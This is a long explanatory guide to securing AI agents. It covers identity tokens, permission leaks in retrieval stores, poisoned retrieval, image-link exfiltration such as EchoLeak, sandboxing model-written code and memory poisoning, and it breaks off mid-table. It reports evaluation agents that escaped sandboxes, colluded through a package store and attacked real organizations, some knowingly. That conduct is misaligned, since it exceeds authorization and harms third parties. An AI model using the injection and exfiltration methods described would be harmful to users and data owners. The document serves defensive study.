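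Limiting an agent to data its user is allowed to see may not be enough, because the agent can combine facts that are harmless separately. An intern allowed to see travel dates and meeting titles might learn of a planned merger from the agent's summary. Booth and colleagues ask how an organization should decide who may see such combined results, but leave the question open.

A background agent, such as one that sorts people's mail overnight, runs with no user present. The developers could give it its own account, which is easy to monitor and switch off, but that account would need access to every mailbox. They could instead store a token from each user. An OAuth access token usually expires soon, so applications also keep a refresh token, which they use to get new access tokens without asking the user again. Each action then stays within one user's permissions, but the application holds a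 long-lived credential for every user.

A separate account suits an agent that doesn't work on behalf of a particular user, such as one that produces a nightly stock report. For an agent that sorts a user's personal mail, stored tokens are better if they allow only sorting and expire unless the user renews them. The token store then needs strong protection.

Delegated identity can make both arrangements easier to control. The agent presents a credential that names both the agent and the person it acts for, and the receiving service allows only actions that both are permitted to take. The service can then log that an agent made the change for that person. If the agent uses the person's session instead, the log may look as though the person made the change directly. The library's back end should therefore record that the deletion came through the assistant.

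### The Salesloft Drift token theft

Drift, a product of the sales-software company Salesloft, powers an AI chatbot that many companies put on their websites. Customers had connected it to Salesforce, where companies keep records about their own customers. Paganini (2025), in *UNC6395 targets Salesloft in Drift OAuth token theft campaign*, reports that in August 2025 attackers stole the OAuth and refresh tokens for these connections and used them to copy data from Salesforce. The attackers then searched the data for further credentials, including keys to Amazon's cloud service.

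According to Google's investigators, the copying lasted from 8 August to at least 18 August and did not involve any vulnerability in Salesforce. Krebs on Security (2025) notes that when Salesloft first notified customers, on 20 August, it told them to reconnect the two products but didn't say that anyone had stolen tokens. Enterprise Security Tech's *Google Warns of Massive Salesforce Data Heist via Salesloft Drift Integration* quotes a Google analyst who knew of more than 700 potentially affected organizations, though fewer may have lost data.

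The theft also went beyond Salesforce. On 9 August the attackers used stolen tokens to open a few Google Workspace mailboxes connected to Drift, according to Wiz's *Compromised Salesloft Drift tokens enable data theft across integrations*. The companies involved revoked tokens, and customers were advised to replace the credentials of every application connected to Drift.

The attackers used the tokens directly, with a Python program that automated the copying, and did not need to trick the chatbot. A scheduling tool that stored the same tokens could have led to the same losses. The case still matters for AI applications because an assistant becomes more useful with each system its owner connects, and each connection may give the vendor another token to store.

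Credentials that expired after each chat would have given the thieves much less time, unless they could also reach the system that issued new ones. Narrower permissions could also have helped, since a website chatbot that only has to add sales inquiries doesn't need a token that can read the customer database.

### Standards for agent identity

NIST's February draft proposed a project to show how existing identity standards could work for agents. For an agent like the overnight mail sorter, some of the candidates would do the following:

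- SPIFFE would give the running program its own cryptographic identity.
- OpenID Connect would confirm who the user is.
- OAuth would issue tokens for the access that the user grants.
- SCIM would help create the agent's account and remove it from every system when the company retires the agent.
- Next Generation Access Control would decide what the agent may reach, with policies that can change in response to events.

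The draft excludes retrieval pipelines and, at first, agents from untrusted outside sources, so the project would start with agents that a company runs itself. In September, NIST (2026) finalized separate guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse.

*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), published on 27 October, sets out ten design principles. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, each agent should have its own identity, which an organization can trace to whoever launched it. Access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. The principles also separate what an agent is allowed to do from what it decides to try, and call for a record of its actions that the agent cannot alter.

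An agent tricked by a stranger's email can still present a valid identity, so better identification won't stop the attack. According to Biometric Update's summary of NIST's principles, stopping such a "confused deputy" takes a combination of delegation, least privilege, separate policies and deterministic access decisions. The February draft also proposed tracking where prompts and data come from and using that to decide what an agent may do. This would come closest to identifying whose instructions led to a request, which a session token doesn't show, but the application would have to track those origins outside the model.

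NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet every principle. Galluzzo (2026) still described the demonstration project as planned in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a conference listing for November. Before the project's practice guide appears, a company can give each agent its own account, attach the user's session where there is one, and set an expiry date on every stored token.

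## Who can read and who can write to a retrieval store

An assistant can make every tool call in the user's own session and still show them a document they aren't allowed to read. This can happen because a retrieval pipeline usually searches its own copy of a company's documents, and the copy may lack the originals' permissions. A user can expose a document this way just by asking an ordinary question, without any attacker involved.

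A separate flaw is that an outsider may be able to write text into the store, where the model will read it while working for someone else. This can happen even if every user sees only permitted documents, so the two flaws need separate fixes. NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which looks for weaknesses in AI systems before release, commonly finds both and counts insecure permissions on retrieval stores among its three most significant findings from dozens of applications.

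### How a salary file loses its permissions

Suppose a company keeps a salary file in a folder that only the payroll team may open. Ruth works in payroll and Daniel works in sales. Both ask the company's new assistant what the head of sales earns. Ruth should get the figure and Daniel should not, but the file's permissions can get lost at any step of the pipeline:

| Step | What the pipeline does | How the permission gets lost |
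|---|---|---|
| Ingest | Copies the file from the payroll folder | The copying account can open every folder, and the code doesn't record who else can |
| Split | Cuts the file into passages | The access list stays with the file's record and doesn't reach the passages |
| Embed | Turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning | The numbers contain no permissions |
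| Index | Stores the embeddings so that similar ones are quick to find | The index keeps an old access list after the folder's list changes |
| Search | Finds the passages closest in meaning to the question | The ranking ignores who is asking |
| Assemble | Puts the best passages into the context window | The model receives whatever the search returned |

The passage that best matches Daniel's question is one he isn't allowed to read. In *Securing the Agent*, Arceo and Narsing (2026) tested a store holding 100 invented documents from each of three departments. When users from one department asked about another's documents, 98–100% of the questions returned at least one forbidden passage. With a permission check, none did. The test was small, but the result without the check is unsurprising because the search had no information about permissions.

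NVIDIA traces lost read permissions to three causes:

- The permissions were wrong at the source. Perhaps someone shared the payroll folder with the whole company years ago, and nobody noticed because few people looked there. The pipeline copies the mistake, and the assistant makes the file easy to find. Only correcting the folder's permissions will help, so before launch a reviewer should log in as an ordinary employee and search for salaries and passwords.
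- The ingestion token can read too much, and the store doesn't reproduce the permissions of the original documents. Narrowing the token helps if the assistant never needs payroll files. If it has to answer Ruth, the token must be able to read them, so the pipeline has to copy the access list along with the text.
- Updates arrive late. If Ruth moves to marketing at noon and the pipeline copies permissions at midnight, she can ask about salaries for another 12 hours. Checking the original folder's permissions at the time of each question would close this gap, at the cost of slower answers.

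Deleting a document can also leave its embeddings in the index. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of research on protecting retrieval systems, describes a case in which an attacker with access to the index could partly reconstruct the deleted text until the owner rebuilt the index. Daniel couldn't do this through the chat window, but the company shouldn't treat the index as less sensitive than the files.

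### Where to check permissions

Developers can filter before the search, filter after it, or tell the model to withhold what the user may not see.

| Method | What happens when Daniel asks | Does it enforce access? |
|---|---|---|
| Filter before search | The database considers only passages that Daniel may read | Yes, if the access lists are right |
| Filter after search | The database searches everything, then code removes the salary passages | Yes, if the lists are right and nothing uses the results before the filter runs |
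| Instruct the model | The salary passages enter the context window with an order not to reveal them | No |

Filtering after the search is the easiest option to build. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) rates it "Insufficient alone", because the forbidden passage has already left the store and one faulty filter would let it reach the model. The survey cites a study in which filtering after the search exposed forbidden text in 86.1% of queries. Arceo and Narsing found no leaks with the same method, but they checked only the filtered results. A reviewer should therefore check whether logs or other components receive the unfiltered results.

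Filtering after the search can also lose good answers. Suppose the search returns five passages, all from the salary file. The filter removes them and Daniel gets nothing, although the sixth-best match was a page on sales pay bands that he may read. In Arceo and Narsing's test, the share of relevant passages among the first five results fell from 100% in a store of 100 passages to 0.2% in one of 50,000. *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026) found no such loss, but its search returned 20 items, and at most eight of them could be forbidden. Filtering before the search avoided the problem in both tests.

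With an early filter, each passage carries a copy of the access list, so changing who may read a large folder means updating every passage from it. Some databases also can't filter during a search. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* combines an early filter with a late one as a second check, and puts the most restricted documents in a separate store. Whichever filter a company chooses has to run on the server, where users can't change it.

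Instructing a model to keep details private does not guarantee that it will. In *TRAP*, Moon, Nam and colleagues (2026) gave 22 models documents with private details, including personnel and pay records, then asked for one of the details. Without a privacy instruction, Claude Sonnet 4.5 revealed it in 93.4% of cases and GPT-5 in 87.2%. Privacy instructions reduced the leaks but also made the models worse at tasks that needed the private details. Newer models may do better.

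Daniel could also lie about his role. On corporate documents, the leak rate was higher when the user claimed to be authorized than when the user was described as unauthorized, by 26.4 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 18.8 for GPT-5. A filter that identifies Daniel by his login isn't affected by what he types about himself.

### Who writes the access lists

Filters depend on correct labels, and a company with a million old files may want a model to label them. *Privacy Conductor* (Thornton, Pritom and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 105 invented documents, mostly from a clinic, and 24 people who might ask for them. When a person wrote the labels, a fixed program outside the model made the intended decision for all 2,520 pairs of person and document, which shows that the program worked but not that the policy was good.

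The researchers then had six models write the labels. The models chose the right sensitivity category for 78–86% of documents, but got the exact list of permitted roles right for only 23–80%. Repeating the same labeling request five times changed between 13 and 124 of the 2,520 access decisions, depending on the model and its settings.

One person wrote the reference labels, so some of the models' errors may be reasonable disagreements. But that can't explain why a model gave inconsistent labels. A better explanation is that a file's text doesn't show who may read it. The text of a salary file, for example, shows that it concerns pay, but not whether the company lets department heads read it. A model can sensibly suggest that a file is sensitive, but someone responsible for the data has to decide who may see it.

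Access based on role alone may also be too broad. Thornton and colleagues required a doctor to be assigned to a patient before reading that patient's record. A company could likewise let managers see salaries only for their own teams. It would have to divide the salary file first, because a label on the whole file can only allow or deny access to all of it.

### How strangers write to the store

Many companies connect their document store to channels that let strangers add text to it. Anyone who knows Ruth's address can send her an email, and if the assistant searches her mail, that email becomes part of the store. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) lists product reviews and support tickets as other such channels, and notes that they can contain instructions that human reviewers can't see. Outsiders can also add text by sharing files with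 an employee, if the pipeline indexes everything that employee can open.

Read permissions don't help here, because Ruth is allowed to read her own mail. The reviewer needs to know who wrote a message, and its access list only records who may see it.

A ticket planted in a shared store may affect everyone who asks about the same subject, while an email may affect only Ruth. NVIDIA warns that such narrow targeting can make an attack extremely hard to detect.

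### Experiments on poisoned retrieval

Planting a document is only the start of an attack. The search has to choose it over the genuine documents, and the model has to act on it. An early result, which *SoK* (2026) cites in a survey of retrieval by agents, was that five planted documents could produce the attacker's chosen answer 90% of the time. Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, objected that many tests of indirect injection had skipped the search and assumed that the model would see the planted text. They tested both steps, with one planted item for each target question:

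| Test | Store | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Is ordinary injected text retrieved? | 11 collections of 26,000 to 8.8 million documents | Never in the top five results |
| Is text tuned to the question retrieved? | The same 11 collections | Nearly always in most collections, and typically over 80% of the time in the two hardest |
| Does one GPT-4o agent send a phishing link to all contacts? | An Enron employee's mailbox | 92–98% |
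| Does one GPT-4o agent run code that steals login keys? | The same mailbox | 2–4% |
| Does a team of GPT-4o agents run such code? | The same mailbox | 72–80% |

The last three rows use the tuned text. A large store did not by itself protect against planted text. Planted text succeeded less often when many genuine documents closely matched the question, so a question that the store barely covers is easier to attack than one with dozens of good answers.

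GPT-4o is an old model, so these rates are weak evidence of how often current models would obey the planted email. The retrieval results are likely to stay valid longer, because they don't depend on the model that writes the answer. However, the attacker needs to guess roughly what the user will ask, and to know or guess which model produces the embeddings. Text tuned for one embedding model reached the top results only 10% of the time with another. Chang and colleagues didn't test searches that combine embeddings with keywords, or systems that reorder the results with a second model, either of which might stop some attacks.

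An attacker gains little by adding a large number of documents to the store. *CamoDocs* (2026) planted 1,000 documents among 5.2 million, ten for each target question. It found that planting too many can make them cluster, which helps a filter remove them.

Like the false storm report, a planted document can do harm without containing any instructions. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026) points out that a page resembling the question can push genuine evidence out of the results. If the assistant reads only five passages and a stranger wrote three of them, even a model that resists every prompt injection may still give the stranger's answer.

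### Limiting what strangers can add

NVIDIA suggests several ways to limit the harm from planted text. The most dependable is to keep a tightly controlled collection of documents for each subject where a wrong answer would matter. If Ruth asks about parental leave, the assistant searches only documents that the personnel department maintains, so it doesn't retrieve any emails. The department has to keep the collection current and avoid pasting in outside text.

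A company can also keep outside email in a separate store, so that it enters the context window only when a question is about email. For shared documents, the assistant can let users choose whether to search their own files, files from people in the organization, or everything. This helps only if the default is narrow, since few people will think about poisoned documents before asking a question. NVIDIA also mentions checking that retrieved text is on topic, but text tuned to match the question may well pass.

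These measures can't keep strangers' text away from an assistant that summarizes the day's email. NVIDIA acknowledges this and says the protection must then come from elsewhere in the application. The company running the assistant can close off ways to send data out. It can also bar the summarizing session from searching other files, so that a malicious email can't get the assistant to fetch the salary file. Keeping outside mail in its own store still protects the assistant when it answers questions that aren't about mail.

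### Indexes and caches shared between customers

A software vendor may keep documents from many companies, called tenants, in one index. The read flaw then exposes one tenant's files to another. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a survey of security in systems that connect models to tools, warns that a tenant could word a query to closely match another tenant's data.

The vendor can filter a shared index by customer or give each customer a separate index. Separate indexes cost more to run, but a query to a shared index can expose other customers' documents if a developer forgets the filter. If the code has to name a separate index, a query that omits the name returns no documents.

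Caches can bypass both arrangements. Suppose the assistant saves answers to common questions and looks them up by the question's wording. Ruth asks what the head of sales earns, and the assistant saves the answer. Daniel then asks the same question and gets Ruth's answer without any search, so the permission filter never runs. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) describes the same failure between customers and attributes it to lookup keys that don't separate tenants or sessions. Within one company, the key also has to reflect what the user may read.

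The software that runs the model has a less obvious cache. To save work, the software stores intermediate calculations for the beginning of a prompt and reuses them when another prompt begins with the same text. According to *Governing the KV Cache* (2026), the lookup key depends only on the text, so customers share these results. Reuse makes responses faster, so a customer who measures response times may be able to tell whether someone else recently sent a particular text. This can confirm a guess but doesn't reveal a document outright. Arceo and Narsing exclude such timing attacks from their guarantee, so their result of zero leaks doesn't cover them.

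Adding the customer's identity to the cache key prevents sharing between customers, but the system then has to repeat some calculations. *Systematization of Knowledge* recommends that every request identify the customer, and that the search, the cache and the model server all check that identity before returning data. A reviewer can test the answer cache by asking the same question from two customers' accounts, one after the other, and then from two accounts with different permissions at the same company.

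## Model output that is displayed or executed

Permission filters control what enters the context window, but developers also have to decide what the application may do with the text that comes out. A common flaw is that a later component treats a model's output as if the developer had written it. Under the least-trusted-input rule, that output may be a stranger's work. The harm depends on what the component does with it:

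- Display: a browser shows the output, and may load images or offer links that it contains.
- Parsing: code takes values such as a file name or an order number from the output and uses them.
- Execution: an interpreter or a database runs the output as a program or a query.

Parsed output can also do harm, even though nothing runs the text. Suppose the shop's assistant files suppliers' invoices under a name that the model takes from each document. If the code adds this name to a folder's path unchecked, a supplier can choose a name that leads to a different folder and overwrite a file there. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents*, published in July 2026, advises developers to sanitize and normalize such names before using them. The code also has to check permission, because a correctly formatted refund call can still name another customer's order.

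### How an image or link carries data out

Models in chat applications usually write Markdown, a simple notation for headings, links and images, which the browser turns into a formatted page. Markdown gives each image as an address, and the browser sends a request to that address to show the picture. This is how an attacker could use a planted review to steal a conversation from the shop's chat window. The review gets the model to add private data to the end of an image address on the attacker's server, which can record the whole address even if it returns no picture. The attacker then has the data before the user finishes reading the answer.

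A link can carry data in the same way, but the user has to click it. The link text may look harmless, such as "Learn more", while the URL contains the user's encoded data.

According to NVIDIA, the security researcher Johann Rehberger described this kind of theft in mid-2023. More than two years later, NVIDIA's testers still counted it among their three most significant findings. Developers may overlook it because web pages normally load images and no line of code looks wrong.

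### EchoLeak

Aim Labs gave the name EchoLeak to the Copilot flaw that let a stranger's email leak private data through an image. Its entry in the CVE catalogue is CVE-2025-32711. Copilot answers employees' questions from their mail, files and chats. Outsiders can't use it, but they can send an employee an email. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, explains how the researchers combined several weaknesses:

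1. They sent an email whose instructions seemed to be meant for its human reader. Microsoft's classifier for prompt injection did not flag it.
2. The email was long and covered many workplace topics. When an employee asked Copilot about one of them, the search was likely to retrieve part of the email.
3. The model followed the instructions and put private data from its context window into the address of an image.
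4. Microsoft's code removed outside links and images from answers, but it recognized only some of the ways to write them.
5. The browser loaded images only from a list of approved addresses. One of these belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch other addresses on request, so it passed the data to the researchers' server.

The second step adds usefully to the experiments on poisoned retrieval, in which ordinary injected text never reached the top five results. The researchers didn't know how Copilot's search worked and didn't tune the email to it. An email that covered many topics was enough for their demonstration, though Ravia gives no success rate.

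"Zero-click" means that the employee doesn't have to open the email or click on anything. They do have to use Copilot, which *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) assumes they do at least occasionally in their normal work. The email also included an instruction to Copilot not to mention it, so at most the employee would have noticed a broken image.

Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection causing concrete data theft in a production system. But Willison (2025), in a blog post with the same title as Ravia's, had already seen the same pattern in a dozen products, and described EchoLeak as another case of the lethal trifecta. EchoLeak was new mainly because it needed no click and could steal anything in Copilot's context window. It was a demonstration, and The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025)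 found no evidence that criminals had used it. Its severity score of 9.3 out of 10 reflects what an attacker could have done.

Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025. Microsoft made some repairs by April, deployed the full fix on its own servers in May, and published an advisory on 11 June. Customers did not have to install anything. Ravia knew of no administrator setting that would have stopped the attack before the fix.

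The gap in the link filter was an implementation bug, which a programmer could fix by adding the missing forms of link. The list of approved addresses had a design flaw. Microsoft had approved its own services as places to load images from, and at least two of them would contact any server on a visitor's behalf. One of these, in SharePoint, worked only if the employee accepted an invitation. The list had 29 different entries, several of which covered whole families of sites, so finding the services that relay requests would have required studying many of them.

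Ravia concludes that AI applications need new guardrails that detect when an outsider's text makes a model use internal data. Aim Labs has developed such a guardrail, so it stands to benefit from this conclusion. The classifier failed because the email read like normal business mail, and a better detector would have to judge the same kind of text. Closing the route by which data leaves the browser works however the attacker words the email.

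### Closing the display channel

NVIDIA suggests four measures, which developers can combine:

| Measure | What it prevents | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Load images only from listed addresses | Automatic requests to an attacker's server | A listed service relays requests, or outsiders can read its logs |
| Show a link's full address before opening it, or make users copy it | Clicks on a disguised link | The user doesn't recognize encoded data in a long address |
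| Remove Markdown, HTML and addresses from the output | Image requests and clicks | The filter misses a form that the browser accepts |
| Display plain text only | Image requests and clicks | Users lose pictures and clickable sources, and can still copy an address by hand |

A list of allowed addresses is the best of these defenses against automatic loading, because the browser enforces it whatever the model writes. For each address on the list, a reviewer should check whether an outsider can see the requests it receives or make it contact another server. The list for images doesn't restrict links, which need their own protection. Showing the full address helps only users who know what to look for, and few people would notice their own data in a string of random-looking characters.

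Sanitizing is weaker if the code searches for dangerous elements and deletes them, as Microsoft's did. Safer code parses the whole answer, keeps a few harmless elements such as headings and lists, and turns everything else into plain text. If the answer contains an image written in an unfamiliar syntax, the page then shows that syntax as odd characters, and the browser doesn't request anything.

Plain text would suit many chatbots, although NVIDIA considers it a last resort. The library's chatbot, for example, gives opening hours and doesn't need images. An assistant that must cite sources can return the number of a retrieved document, and the application can look up the document's address in its own records. The attacker then can't supply an address for the assistant to fill with data. Copying addresses from the retrieved text would be less safe, as the leak through Claude's page-fetching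 tool showed.

Reddy and Gujral also recommend putting outside email inside tags and telling the model never to obey instructions there. Tagging is only a guardrail and can't replace control over what the browser loads. They report that Microsoft now strips some links and images from incoming mail before Copilot reads it. This keeps the model from copying the addresses that were removed, but it can still compose a new one.

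### Code and queries that a model writes

Suppose the shop gives its managers an assistant for analyzing returned goods. A manager asks which kettle customers returned most often in March. The model writes a short program to count the returns, and the application runs it with a function that executes text as code, such as Python's `exec` or `eval`. The model has also read the comments customers typed when returning their kettles. If one of those comments contains instructions, the customer who wrote it may have influenced the program.

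The program runs inside the application, so the operating system can't distinguish it from the developer's own code. The program can read the application's files and passwords, use its open database connection, and contact any server the application can. An attacker who controls the program therefore has all the application's rights without stealing a password. Security engineers call this remote code execution.

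NVIDIA describes running model-generated code as one of the most serious problems its testers keep finding. Developers often start by running the code to draw charts, then do the same for calculations, database queries and data analysis. The function that executes the code may be deep inside a library, where the application's developers have never seen it.

Filtering the code before running it doesn't solve the problem. daily.dev's *How code execution drives key risks in agentic AI systems* summarizes an NVIDIA case study of CVE-2024-12366, a vulnerability that let attackers get past such a filter by using functions from libraries that the application trusted. A program can achieve the same effect in countless ways, so a filter can't anticipate them all, just as a list of forbidden phrases can't cover every wording.

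Database queries have a similar problem. The web shop's fix for malicious search terms doesn't help here, because the model writes the whole command. The shop should run the command under a database account that can only read the table of returns, so that a malicious query can't delete anything. The query can still read every customer's details in that table, and an image in the answer could then send them to the attacker, so the shop should also limit what the answer can display.

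### Permitted functions or a sandbox

NVIDIA prefers to fix this by having the model choose from a fixed set of functions that developers have written and approved. The shop's model could select "count returns by product" and supply a month and a category. Ordinary code would check both values and run the count. A malicious comment could make the model choose the wrong month, but it couldn't add a new operation.

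A fixed list of functions limits managers to questions that the developers anticipated. Developers may be tempted to add more general functions, and one of these can undo the protection. NVIDIA found that lists of permitted commands gave limited protection to coding agents, whose normal work includes running a project's tests and installing packages. Both run whatever code is in the files, which an attacker may have written. A second model that reviews commands tends to approve these because they are routine. The security reviewer should therefore check whether any function on the list can itself run code.

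A sandbox suits tasks that require new code. It limits what the code can reach, since the code may be hostile. The operating system or a virtual machine has to enforce these limits, because an application can inspect a command before starting it but can't see what the program does once it is running. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, published in January 2026, notes that attackers commonly use an approved tool to start a forbidden one. Limits enforced by the operating system apply to both tools.

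The shop could use fixed functions for routine questions and a sandbox for unusual ones. The sandbox would need only a copy of the returns table without the customers' names and addresses. Hostile code could still produce a false count, but it would have access to little data worth stealing.

### What a sandbox has to withhold

NVIDIA wrote its January guidance mainly for coding agents that run on developers' computers. It calls three controls mandatory and recommends several others:

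| What to withhold | Why | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Network connections, except to approved addresses | Hostile code can send data out or let an attacker control it remotely | Mandatory |
| Writing to files outside the project folder | Other programs may run those files automatically | Mandatory |
| Changing the agent's configuration, wherever it is stored | Some settings start programs outside the sandbox | Mandatory |
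| Reading files outside the project folder | They may contain passwords or other projects | Recommended |
| Credentials that the task doesn't need | Hostile code can use or reveal them | Recommended |
| Direct access to the host's kernel, the core of its operating system | A bug there could give control of the whole computer | Recommended |
| Files left over from earlier tasks | They may contain secrets or code that an attacker can use | Recommended |

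Configuration files need care because many are inside the project folder, where the agent can otherwise write freely. If an agent adds a harmful setting and the project's owner shares the folder, the setting can affect everyone who downloads a copy. NVIDIA wants people to edit these files by hand, with no option to approve an agent's request to change them. It also warns that many products sandbox only the command line, while other features start programs outside the sandbox.

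Ordinary containers, a common way to separate programs, share the host's kernel. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so a bug in that kernel doesn't immediately expose the host. Running a virtual machine takes extra computing time, but NVIDIA considers this modest compared with the time spent waiting for the model. Destroying the machine after each task removes any leftover files.

Protecting credentials probably belongs among the mandatory controls. NVIDIA's testers reported in July that strict network rules stopped them from sending secrets out directly, but that they could often persuade the agent to print the secrets in the chat window. Developers usually keep passwords in environment variables, settings that a program receives when it starts. This is reasonable when only their own code is running, but an agent that can run commands can list all the variables. NVIDIA recommends that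 a separate service hold the credentials and issue a short-lived token for each task. Its *How to Govern Autonomous Agents in Enterprise AI Factories* describes a design in which proxies handle the credentials, so the agent's process never receives the raw secret.

Outbound network rules matter as much as process isolation because they protect different people. Process isolation protects the host computer, but if the sandbox has an open internet connection, the code can still send out the files it was given, receive commands from an attacker, or attack another company. Even looking up a website's name can carry data out, because the name itself reaches an outside server. NVIDIA therefore advises limiting these lookups to trusted servers.

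Strict network rules forced NVIDIA's testers to do everything through the agent, which slowed them down and made their attacks less reliable. NVIDIA doesn't publish success rates with and without each control, so its rankings are based on its testers' experience. Its guidance doesn't cover false or manipulated answers. A sandbox can keep a hostile program from stealing the shop's data, but the program can still return a false result that leads a manager to order the wrong kettles.

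### Evaluations that reached real organizations

In July 2026, two AI developers disclosed that models had attacked real organizations from test environments without authorization. The models were taking cybersecurity evaluations, in which a developer measures their skill by asking them to break into practice systems. Because these evaluations deliberately involve hostile behavior, isolating the test environment matters more than it does for most applications.

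Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the simpler failure. The prompt said that the environment was a simulation without internet access, but the machines could reach the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the environments. Neither company had noticed. In six runs, models got into the systems of three organizations. The most serious incident exposed credentials and several hundred rows of production data.

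The sentence about internet access was only a description, so it couldn't block a connection. It also made the situation more dangerous, because the models mistook real companies' systems for part of the exercise. Anthropic suggests that stating more clearly which systems were in scope would probably have prevented the incidents. A clearer prompt might have helped, but only as a guardrail. In four of the six runs, a model recognized that its target was real and continued anyway.

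Anthropic found the six runs among 141,006 that it reviewed, or about one in 23,500. That low rate is weak evidence that the boundary was secure in the other runs, since a model that can complete its exercise is less likely to try to get past it. Five of the six runs began when a model had trouble reaching its intended target. The earliest incidents date from April, but Anthropic didn't discover them until it searched its records in late July. The two organizations it had reached by then hadn't noticed the intrusions.

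Anthropic started that search because of an attack on Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models and data. Between 11 and 13 July, agents in an OpenAI evaluation ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents worked in sandboxes, some without internet access, and could install software from a package store that OpenAI ran internally. The store had internet access because it had to download the packages.

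OpenAI had blocked direct connections from the sandboxes, but it assumed that the package store would only deliver packages. Vulnerabilities in the store let the agents use its connection. The Teams service in EchoLeak had the same role. In both cases, the designers approved a service for one purpose without checking that it couldn't pass on other requests.

The boundary between agents was also missing. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated communicated through the package store, and about 700 joined the attack. METR understood that the store wasn't designed to keep its users' activity separate. Separate sandboxes couldn't isolate the agents while they all used the same store.

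Impossible tasks are an especially hard test of the boundary. The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed were among those 198. If a boundary has held only while agents were making progress, it may not have been tested much.

OpenAI also had earlier signs of the problem. In late May, one of its teams saw agents reach the internet when they weren't supposed to. In late June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about the evaluation, but the staff on call advised that the evaluation didn't have to stop. After agents caused an outage, OpenAI rebuilt the package store and resumed the tests on 7 July. The next day, agents reached the internet again. OpenAI says the leaders handling the outage didn't know about the agents' messages or understand their significance.

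Most of what outsiders know about these boundaries comes from the companies themselves. METR's team spent six days at OpenAI studying how the agents behaved. It did not set out to confirm OpenAI's report, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's text. Anthropic was still discussing an independent review with METR when it published its account. However, both companies admit failures that reflect badly on them, and METR's findings about the package store agree with OpenAI's.

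### How to verify isolation

Anthropic acknowledges that checking every route to the internet before the evaluations could have revealed its open connection. The simplest check is to try to contact an outside test server from inside the sandbox. At OpenAI, this check could have given false reassurance because the network rules blocked direct connections. A tester also has to list every service the sandbox can reach, find out what each one can reach, and see whether it will relay a request.

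For the shop's returns assistant, a reviewer could run a harmless test program in the sandbox with a dummy password on the host. The program should fail to do any of the following:

- Contact the reviewer's test server, either directly or through a service it is allowed to use.
- Look up a made-up name on the reviewer's own name server.
- Read the dummy password or any other file outside its folder.
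- Change its own configuration or network rules.
- Find a file that an earlier test left behind.

These tests have to run again whenever the network, the sandbox or a service it uses changes. OpenAI warns that several unrelated changes over days or weeks can combine to open a gap, and it is building automated tests that use its own models to look for such gaps.

Passing every test doesn't rule out unknown vulnerabilities, such as those in OpenAI's package store. OpenAI has therefore removed the store from its research sandboxes. It now requires two separate layers of network control for high-risk work, one at the sandbox and one in the surrounding infrastructure, and is adding protections to stop a compromised service from changing its own network rules. The shop has a simpler option because counting returned kettles doesn't require any outside service. Its sandbox can run without a network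 connection and receive the returns table as a file.

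## Memory, third-party tools and messages between agents

Destroying a sandbox after each task removes whatever an attacker left in it. But many assistants keep notes between conversations so that users don't have to repeat themselves, and an attacker may have written some of those notes.

This is one case of a wider design flaw, in which text loses the label identifying its source when it passes from one session, supplier or agent to another. Without that label, the receiving component can't identify the least trusted author, so it can't apply the least-trusted-input rule. Memory, third-party tools and messages between agents lose the label in different ways, so each needs its own repair.

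### How a stranger's sentence becomes a user's preference

Suppose the shop's manager has an assistant that can read web pages, book deliveries and save notes about her preferences.

1. In March she asks it to summarize an article about packaging. A courier company has planted a sentence in the article, claiming that the reader prefers that company for fragile goods.
2. The model calls the memory tool and saves a note that the user prefers this courier.
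3. The conversation ends, and the article is no longer in any context window.
4. Three weeks later she asks for a delivery of kettles. The application adds the note to the context window along with her genuine preferences, and the model books the courier.

A reviewer reading only the second conversation would see the developer's instructions, the manager's request and her notes. None of this looks like outside text, and the note reads like something the manager said herself.

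*Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that memory systems often summarize or rewrite what they store, so an attack can work as long as the stored note keeps the attacker's meaning. Searching the notes for known attack phrases would therefore miss many attacks.

A direct call to the memory tool is also not the only way in. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, describe four ways that agents write to memory:

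- Some text tells the agent to remember something.
- The system prompt asks the model to save whatever seems useful.
- The model condenses a long conversation to save space. A false claim that appears in several documents may survive because the repetition makes it look important.
- The agent turns a finished task into a procedure that it can reuse. A planted step may then run whenever the agent does similar work.

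### Experiments on memory poisoning

In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) tested each stage of such an attack on six models. They made 700 pairs, each combining a document, such as a news article, legal filing or piece of code, with a false note about the user. 500 of the notes concerned opinions and preferences, and the other 200 were meant to change what an agent does. An automated search had already refined the wording of the attack.

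The table shows results for the 200 action notes when the model managed its own memory and the later request was on a related subject. The researchers tested the later stages with planted notes already in the store, so the last two columns don't depend on the first.

| Model | Saved the note | Note retrieved later | Acted on the retrieved note |
|---|---|---|---|
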